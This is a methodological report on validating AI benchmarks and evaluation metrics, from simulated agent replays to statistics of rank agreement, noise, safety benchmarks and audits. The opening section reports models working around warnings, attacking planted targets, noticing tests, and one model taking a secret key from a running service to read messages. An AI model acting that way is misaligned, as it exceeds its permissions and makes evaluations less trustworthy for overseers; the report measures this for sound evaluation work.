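### Agents and simulated tools

An agent's work is harder to replay because the next step depends on files, programs and websites that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to prevent. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses. In tests on its employees' coding tasks, a judge saw a real and a simulated record side by side and at first mistook the simulated one for real in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5% after the simulator got access to the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.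 A judge that couldn't tell the records apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor checked for serious misbehavior, meaning actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Worked around a warning, in a test built for this | 64% | 19% |
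| Attacked a planted target, in a test built for this | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehavior in simulated internal use | 0.135% | 0.063% |

All three measures favor Astra, although their levels differ greatly. The constructed tests were a good guide to which model was safer here, but the 0% would have been a poor estimate of how often Astra oversteps its authority. It did so in 34 tasks in the simulation, and in one of them it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

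Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI gives less weight to the comparison with the original records because several models produced them. It prefers the side-by-side test, in which a judge picked Astra's simulated record as the real one 42.6% of the time. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not miss the same things as Astra.

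OpenAI also repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though this check can't rule out awareness that the models didn't state.

Outside evaluators who can't replay private conversations can use public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. That is accurate enough for a rough check on a company's figures for chat. WildChat predates most work with agents, so it is little help in predicting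 how agents will behave.

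## Comparing a metric with a direct measure of use

OpenAI could check its replay forecasts because it later observed how its models behaved with real users. Evaluators can test other metrics in much the same way, by scoring the same models with the metric and with a criterion, a more direct measure of the deployed use. Truong and Koyejo, in *AI Measurement Science*, a 2026 textbook, count agreement with a criterion as one of five kinds of evidence that a test is valid. The comparison takes four steps:

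1. Name the decision that the score will support, the models it concerns and the cost of a mistake.
2. Choose a criterion that measures the result users want and shares as little as possible with the metric. If the same judge model grades both, its biases will make them agree.
3. Score the same versions of the same models on both, with the settings and tools that users will have.
4. Compare the levels and the order, and work out how much of the agreement could be due to chance.

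Evaluators often skip the first step. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that many disputes about benchmarks arise because one side wants to know whether a model is improving and the other wants to know whether it is good enough to use. A development team that misreads a score may lose a training cycle, but if a regulator or a hospital misreads one, the harm falls on people who had no part in the measurement.

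### An example with five models

Suppose a company wants a model to handle customer requests. It has benchmark scores for five models, and its staff review how each model deals with a random sample of real requests.

| Model | Metric | Criterion | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 61% | 21 points |
| B | 78% | 50% | 28 points |
| C | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| D | 70% | 38% | 32 points |
| E | 66% | 45% | 21 points |

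The level gap (metric minus criterion) averages 24.6 points, so the benchmark greatly overstates how often the models succeed.

The metric orders the models A, B, C, D, E, and the criterion orders them A, C, B, E, D. Five models form ten pairs, and the two orders differ only on B versus C and D versus E. Ranking agreement, the share of pairs in the same order, is 8/10, or 80%. A random order would average 50%. Many studies instead report Kendall's τ, which without ties is twice the ranking agreement minus 1, or 0.6 here.

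Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_n²) / (n × (n² − 1))

A has the same rank in both orders, and the other four models each move by one place. The squared differences add up to 4, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

Whether the benchmark is good enough depends on the decision. If the company wants the best model, it would correctly choose A from the benchmark scores. If A is too expensive, it would choose B, which handles 50% of requests, although C handles 54%. If the company requires a success rate of at least 60%, all five models pass on the benchmark, but only A passes in the staff review.

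Five models is also a small sample. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and eight of these rankings have a correlation of at least 0.8 with the criterion. A metric unrelated to customer requests would therefore reach that correlation about 7% of the time.

### Noise in the criterion

A criterion is usually expensive, so evaluators often apply it to only a few cases. The resulting noise makes a good metric look worse. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models rather than chance. If the errors in the two measures are independent,

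observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of criterion)

If the true correlation is 0.9, the benchmark's reliability is 0.95 and the criterion's is 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √(0.95 × 0.5), or 0.62. This reduction is called attenuation. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations between scores and a reasonable approximation for rank correlations.

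To estimate the criterion's reliability, evaluators can score the models twice, with separate cases and reviewers, and correlate the results. METR's use of already merged human patches as a baseline served a similar purpose, but it corrected the level rather than the ranking. Reviewing more cases also helps. OnlineStatBook, a statistics textbook, explains that longer tests are more reliable. With k times as many cases of the same kind, a reliability of r becomes

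k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Four times as many cases would raise the criterion's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, and the expected correlation from 0.62 to 0.78.

When the budget for reviewers is fixed, the best way to use it depends on whether the goal is to rank models or to measure their success rates. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one label per case, because labeling new cases helps more than getting second opinions on old ones. But if reviewers wrongly reverse 10% of their verdicts, two models with true success rates of 90% and 80% will score about 82% and 74%. With enough cases, the order will be right, but both scores will still be too low.

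Reliability can't reveal an error that is the same every time. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. A judge model that consistently rates long answers too high has the same problem, and dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula won't correct for it. Judge models can also be noisier than people. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial benchmark where agreement was 0.61 for a judge model and 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

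### Too wide a range and too many candidates

The correlation between two measures depends on how widely the tested models vary in ability, as well as on the noise in the measures. Suppose a model's score on each measure is its general ability plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 20² / (20² + 5²), or 0.94. It falls to 0.5 if abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, and to 0.14 if they have one of 2 points. The metric is equally accurate in all three cases. A benchmark's makers can therefore report an impressive correlation by including old, weak models, even though the benchmark is of little help to a buyer choosing among the three leading ones. Evaluators should calculate the agreement separately for the models the buyer is considering.

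Trying many metrics and keeping the one that agrees best with the criterion also inflates the measured agreement. If 20 metrics are unrelated to the criterion and to one another, there is about a 75% chance that at least one reaches a correlation of 0.8 on five models. Yandex's 94% agreement for its selected code datasets has this weakness, as does a checkpoint's score on the questions used to select it. Choosing the metric on some models and reporting its agreement on others, preferably ones released later, avoids the problem.

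### Predicting large models from small ones

Training a large model on every candidate dataset is too expensive, so developers routinely train small models and assume that the best dataset for these will also be best for the large one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training the larger models too. It used 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models.

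The metric was a small model's average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, and the criterion was the billion-parameter models' average accuracy on the same tests. Magnusson and colleagues averaged the criterion over three complete runs because the standard deviation of accuracy between runs could reach 2 points. They call ranking agreement "decision accuracy" because each pair of datasets represents a choice a developer might face.

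Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of these choices right, using roughly 2% of the computation needed to train the large models. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better with the same amount of computation.

The average hides large differences between tests. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave useful predictions with a hundred-thousandth of the computation. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, predictions were barely better than guessing unless they came from partly trained versions of the large models themselves.

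The probability that small models assigned to the right answer predicted large models' accuracy at least as well as the small models' own accuracy did, and on five of the ten tests it did better. After training on a better dataset, a small model may still choose the wrong option almost every time but give the right one more probability. Accuracy doesn't reflect that improvement, even though the improvement can indicate which dataset will produce the more accurate large model.

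Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell which benchmarks support such predictions. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints / their average score

and divide the first by the second. Suppose models score between 40% and 50% on one benchmark, with an average of 45%, and a model's score varies by 1 point from checkpoint to checkpoint. The ratio is 10. On another benchmark, scores range from 40% to 60% and average 50%, but they vary by 5 points between checkpoints. The ratio is only 4, so the second benchmark is worse at separating models despite the wider spread.

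Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79. Neither the signal nor the noise predicted it well alone. Developers can also use the ratio to improve a test. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points compared with using all 57, so a longer test isn't always better for comparing models.

Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of poor questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects where at least 5% of questions had errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because we would expect about seven by chance.

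They also recommend replacing accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answers. This raised decision accuracy from 77.0% to 83.7% on the average of 30 benchmarks, and from 68.3% to 95.3% on the programming test MBPP. However, their definition of decision accuracy uses the same metric for the small and large models, so the switch changed the criterion as well as the metric. Some of the gain may come from the new criterion being easier to predict. The *DataDecide* result on answer probabilities is better evidence for developers who care about accuracy, because its criterion stayed the same.

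Both studies use a larger model's score on the same benchmark as the criterion, and that score does not measure deployed use. A benchmark could have an excellent ratio and predict large models' scores perfectly while testing something no user needs. These methods are useful for rejecting benchmarks that are too noisy to guide a decision, but the remaining benchmarks still need a comparison with real work.

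### A competition with hidden tasks

Competitions often rank entrants on public tasks and then test them on hidden ones. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines an IBM-led contest for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment. Every entry used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. Teams on the planning track improved the instructions for dividing a job into steps, and teams on the execution track improved the software that carried out the steps. The public phase had 11 tasks, and the hidden phase had 11 new ones about types of equipment that the teams hadn't seen.

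| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

On the planning track, scores fell by 11.3 points, but the ranking partly held. Some of that fall may be selection bias, because the organizers took each team's best public entry. On the execution track, the average hardly changed, but the ranking had no visible relation to the public ranking. The public leader dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, and two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. An average gap close to zero is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is right.

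The correlation of −0.13 is weak evidence because it covers only 13 of the 149 registered teams, and those 13 had just five different public scores among them. In their position paper, Patel and colleagues put the 95% interval at −0.64 to +0.45 and call the result "suggestive only". The retrospective goes further and concludes that public execution scores carried no signal about hidden performance, which the data can't establish.

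Attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by measurement noise, could by itself explain a correlation near zero. With 11 tasks and a success rate of about 55%, each team's measured rate has a standard error of roughly 15 percentage points. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, each phase would have a reliability of 10² / (10² + 15²), or 0.31. Even if skill on the public tasks carried over perfectly, the expected correlation would be only about 0.31, which is well inside the interval. The leader's fall from eight tasks to five could also be due to chance.

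The planning track had a different problem. Its public test did not separate the leading entries. A submission practically identical to the organizers' starter template tied for the highest public score with one whose prompt was about 12 times as long. On the hidden tasks, the longer prompt scored 63.6% and the near-copy of the template scored 54.5%, a difference of only one task.

The contest's official result would have been a poor criterion for judging the public scores. The result weighted the public scores at 60% and the hidden scores at 30%, so its agreement with the public ranking would have come largely from the weighting itself. The winner also depended on the choice of weights and scaling. When Patel and colleagues recalculated the result with 80 combinations of the two, the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

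*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes three checks of whether a ranking carries over to new conditions:

- Hold out some of the benchmark's own tasks. This is the easiest check to pass, so a pass means little and a failure is serious.
- Rank agents on all but one type of equipment, test them on the remaining type, and repeat for each type.
- Change the wording without changing the task, for example by renaming "Chiller 6" or adding irrelevant details.

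The second check comes closest to what a buyer with different equipment needs to know. All three checks would need far more tasks and teams than the contest had.

The paper also proposes that leaderboards rank agents by predictive validity, the correlation between rankings on seen and unseen tasks. That correlation describes a whole ranking, so it can't be used to score a single agent. The paper would instead rank agents by a score, which is each agent's average minus penalties for unstable ranks and uneven results. Patel and colleagues haven't yet set the weights, and plan to choose those that maximize agreement with rankings on unseen tasks. Without a check on further tasks, the score would then have the same selection problem as a metric chosen from 20 candidates.

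### When rankings carry over

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks as a way to rank models. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Princeton University Press, October 2026), he investigates why they have worked despite their flaws. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

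Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Image recognition provides strong evidence for this. Models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

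Those designs all learned from the same data, whereas language models differ in how well their training prepared them for a given test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried the remedy Hardt suggests in his essay. They fine-tuned each of 61 open models on a benchmark's training examples before testing it on that benchmark, and repeated this for 24 benchmarks.

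Without the fine-tuning, Kendall's τ between two benchmarks averaged 0.52, so they ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. The fine-tuning raised the average to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement between the benchmarks and perplexity on text written after the models' release also rose, from 0.48 to 0.74. Unequal preparation therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement between benchmarks, and to be part of the reason perplexity appears to be a poor guide.

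The wide range of models makes these figures look better than they would for most buyers. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the main factor behind the scores after fine-tuning closely followed pretraining computation. The high agreement may largely reflect bigger models beating smaller ones on nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within the Qwen family, but those models also ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A test on models of similar size and cost would be more useful to someone choosing among them.

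The method also ranks models by how well they will perform after fine-tuning for a task, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt an open model. But someone who will use a chatbot as it is needs to know how well it works now, including any advantage from its earlier training. Because the study compares benchmarks only with one another, it can't show that their shared ranking matches the results of real work.

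### When the metric becomes a target

A comparison between a metric and a direct measure of use covers only the models tested. Its result may not hold for later models, because developers may change how they train once a benchmark matters to them. Truong and Koyejo argue that Goodhart's law applies more strongly as more investors, buyers and regulators rely on a score.

In the five-model example, suppose E's developer trains it on material that resembles the benchmark. E's metric score rises from 66% to 80%, but it still handles 45% of real requests. E moves from last place to second on the benchmark, ahead of B and C, which are better in use. Ranking agreement falls only from 80% to 70%, and Spearman's correlation from 0.8 to 0.6. With so few models, an evaluator could easily mistake either change for noise.

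E's own level gap is a clearer sign, because it jumps from 21 points to 35. Evaluators should therefore check each model's gap as well as the overall agreement, and repeat the comparison when new models come out. They also need to keep the criterion's cases private, because if developers can train on those too, both scores may rise together without any improvement for users.

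## Checks that need no data from deployment

The most direct way to test a metric is to compare it with a criterion, but that requires results from real work. Those results don't exist for a model that nobody has used yet, and many buyers can't afford to collect them. Evaluators can still examine a benchmark's design, see which other scores it agrees with, change its items and read the answers behind a score. A failed check can be reason enough to distrust a metric, but passing all of them doesn't show that the metric predicts how well a model performs in deployment.

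### A review of 445 benchmarks

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability or property that the benchmark's makers want to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how the makers of 445 language-model benchmarks dealt with it. (Andrew Bean also led the medical trial with members of the public.)

The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

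| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions covered contested concepts, such as harmlessness. About 39% of the benchmarks took at least some items from whatever datasets were easy to get. Using such items can limit what a score means. For example, the AIME mathematics exam bans calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers, and a good score on it doesn't show that a model can handle less convenient numbers.

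Two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the percentages are approximate. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark makers:

1. Define the ability or property, and measure its parts separately.
2. Keep out unrelated skills, such as following a strict output format.
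3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. If items come from older datasets, report the limitations they bring.
5. Test for contamination, and keep some items private.
6. Report uncertainty, and justify the number of items.
7. Study the errors to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for another reason.
8. Explain why the task and metric are good evidence for the claim.

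They applied it to GSM8K and judged it generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly so for "logical reasoning".

The checklist is most useful for finding specific weaknesses, because it can't measure how much they matter. SWE-bench Verified would do well on several points, yet its scores were far above the rate at which maintainers would have merged the patches.

### The latent factor model

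Two other checks compare scores from different tests. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability correlate with one another, and discriminant validity means that they correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities. If scores on a mathematics test correlate as strongly with scores on a history quiz as with scores on another mathematics test, they give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

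The latent factor model is the standard way to check both at once. It assumes that a few hidden abilities, called factors, produce the scores on many tests:

score on a test = loading₁ × ability₁ + loading₂ × ability₂ + … + error

A loading is how strongly a test depends on an ability. Suppose mathematics and history are unrelated abilities, and all scores and abilities are on a standard scale. Two mathematics tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on mathematics and zero on history. A history quiz has loadings of 0.1 on mathematics and 0.9 on history. To get the expected correlation between two tests, multiply their loadings on each ability and add the products. This gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the two mathematics tests, but only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first mathematics test and the quiz. If all three tests instead had a loading of 0.8 on one general ability, every pair would have an expected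 correlation of 0.64. In practice, a program estimates the loadings from the observed correlations.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fitted factor models to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 kinds of puzzle. In the basic version, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the puzzles had in common, and language models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Kearns suspected that this factor mainly reflected model size, and built a version in which size influences every ability and scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. The largest factor then explained only 41%, and the next two explained 36% and 14%.

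Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size, but the thesis's comparisons point to a different cause, because a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The new model had a lower average error than an earlier method when predicting scores on left-out puzzles (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

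The number and size of the factors therefore depend on technical choices, and a person still has to decide what each factor means. The method is better at showing that two tests do not measure separate abilities than at identifying the abilities a model has.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Discriminant validity matters a lot for safety tests, because a developer may present a higher score as progress on safety when the model has only become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked for this in three steps:

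1. Score a few dozen models on 12 ability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.
2. Combine these into one capabilities score, using the weighted sum that best captures the differences between the models.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
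| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation in the ability benchmarks, which implies that a typical ability benchmark correlates with it at about 0.84. So the top three safety benchmarks were almost as strongly correlated with general ability as the ability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem.

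The choice of metric alone can cause misspecification. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence scores 0.24, while another perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

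When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, a better score is weak evidence of any specific work on safety. The correlation doesn't make the benchmark wrong, since more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random numbers would also have one.

Later research partly supports the claim. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to ability benchmarks than to others with the same label, though the relation to ability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. The main findings held for models released both before and after October 2024. Tests of refusal and over-refusal worked as intended, since models that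 refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

BBQ, a test of social bias, can be misleading. An item might mention that Maria and John go to the gym together and then ask who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings by reasoning tests than with rankings by other bias tests, yet Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

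A shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did, so two tests may agree just because both use multiple choice or a judge model.

These checks need many models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety measures across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Among random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude.

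### The real floor of a metric

People usually compare a score with random guessing, but a program without the ability can often do better than that. The constant reply that beat leading models on AlpacaEval and the model that picked answers without seeing the questions are two examples. Evaluators can make such tests routine by running several of these programs on every benchmark:

- one that gives the same answer to every item, tried with each possible answer;
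- one that sees the options or the answer format but not the question;
- for agents, one that submits nothing or leaves every file unchanged.

The best score among them is the metric's real floor, and a score near it is no evidence of the ability.

Wang and colleagues applied the first of these to R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of agents' work are unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

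F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, which is 52.7%. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the F1 would be 0.947.

| | Harmless records judged harmless | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0% | 0.50 | 0.690 |
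| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.52 | about 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 97% | 0.76 | 0.702 |

Llama's F1 can be calculated from its other two figures. Its F1 is level with o3-mini's, although Llama raises a false alarm on almost every harmless record. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on harmless and unsafe records, distinguishes the two models.

Five of the 21 models scored below the constant answer, although all five could partly distinguish the two kinds of record. When this happens, the evaluator should replace the metric before drawing conclusions about the models. The evaluator also should not subtract the floor from a model's score to estimate its "true" ability, because the model may not have used the shortcut.

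### Changed items

If a model has learned an ability, its score should not drop when evaluators change the questions without changing their difficulty. They can reword a question, change its names and numbers, or write new questions of the same kind. New questions are the best test for contamination, because the model can't have seen them. GSM1k, from 2024, is a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. Bean and colleagues cite significant drops in score on new questions similar to GSM8K's as a likely sign of contamination.

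GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. It reported lower scores across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) points out that the largest drops, up to 65%, came from inserting irrelevant clauses.

A re-examination by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, weakened that conclusion. It tested 20 open models and found a significant change in only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, so some of the drop could come from harder arithmetic rather than memorization.

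When the number of problems is small, a drop in score can also be due to chance. Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 original problems and 90 of the changed versions, failing seven it had solved in their original form and solving two it had not. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the 5-point drop could be due to chance.

Two papers suggest that stronger models cope better with superficial changes, but not with every kind of change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that stronger models largely handled new wording and formats. They still failed on questions with impossible premises, where the right response is to decline to answer. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and members of the GPT-5 series. It found that changes in meaning lowered accuracy,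 most of all when combined with other changes.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of leading models doing worse on olympiad-style problems after changes such as adding irrelevant information or using a different setting. These selected examples show that such failures occur, but not how often. All three studies also predate the leading models of late 2026.

Before blaming memorization for a drop in scores on new test items, an evaluator should check that the new items are as hard as the original ones, for instance by giving both sets to people. Models that finished training before the original test appeared are another control. If they also do worse on the new items, the new items are probably harder.

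A stable score rules out only some explanations. For example, a model that can solve any school mathematics problem may still be bad at doing a company's accounts.

### Reading transcripts

Testing a model on changed items can reveal that its score is too high, and reading individual answers can show why. A random sample is enough to find common problems. If 10% of passes are undeserved, a reader who checks 30 at random has a 96% chance of seeing at least one undeserved pass.

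Answers marked wrong should be checked just as carefully. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded answers from six physics benchmarks and found wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all six. The published scores substantially understated what the models could do.

Language models can do much of the reading, as long as their findings are tested. *TestJack* (2026) has an agent examine a coding run that passed and write new tests that might expose faults. A second agent keeps or rejects those tests after checking them against the task's instructions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) looks for the opposite error, tests that reject correct work. When a model flags a test as possibly unfair, an agent writes a solution that follows the instructions but differs in the disputed detail. The flag counts only if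 the test rejects that solution. Models still have to judge whether the solution is reasonable. Repairing problems is also harder than finding them, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the study's checks.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) also treats automatic flags for leaked answers only as leads, which a person must confirm from the original source.

### Audit trails and their cost

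Few buyers can repeat this work for every benchmark, so it helps if somebody publishes the results. Ganhotra's rule for coding scores, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", would also apply to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal test called Expert-SWE without disclosing what was in the test or how anyone had checked it.

Benchmark makers can provide part of this record with almost no effort, because they already have the information. Yet *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that the original SWE-bench paper gave neither a release tag for the benchmark nor a version number for the grader.

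Expert review is the main expense. With three developers per task, the screening for SWE-bench Verified took 5,097 reviews, which would take about 850 hours even at ten minutes each. At the cheap end, Manifund's *Independent audits of AI benchmarks with receipts anyone can re run* is a request for $10,000 to fund about ten audits. That may pay for rerunning a grader and checking records, but is hardly enough for several experts per task. To compare many benchmarks with one another, Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computation on high-end chips. They published their data, so the makers of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare results with much less computation.

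Publication also has a risk, because developers can use a list of a test's hidden requirements to train for exactly those requirements. A benchmark's owner could publish the verdict on each task immediately and hold back the details until the benchmark is retired. Outsiders could then recalculate scores without the bad tasks. This can change the rankings, as it did in an audit of SWE-bench Verified cited in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026).

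### Deciding whether to trust a score

A reader who has to make a decision can take the cheapest checks first:

1. Write down the decision, and whether it needs the best model or a minimum success rate.
2. Read about 20 items and the scoring rule. If the items don't resemble the intended work, or the rule ignores the mistakes that would do the most harm, don't base the decision on the score.
3. Check that the score belongs to the exact model and setup on offer, that it isn't the best of several attempts, and that the lead is larger than the margin of error.
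4. Find the score of a constant answer and of a program that can't see the question. Ignore any result close to the better of the two.
5. Look for results on new or changed items of equal difficulty. If there are none and the test is public, assume that the score may be too high.
6. For a safety score, or any claim about a specific ability, check whether it mostly follows general ability.
7. Read an independent audit, or about 30 passes and 30 failures.
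8. If the score survives, use it to make a shortlist, and test those models on a sample of the real work. If a mistake could seriously hurt someone, don't deploy a model without that last test.
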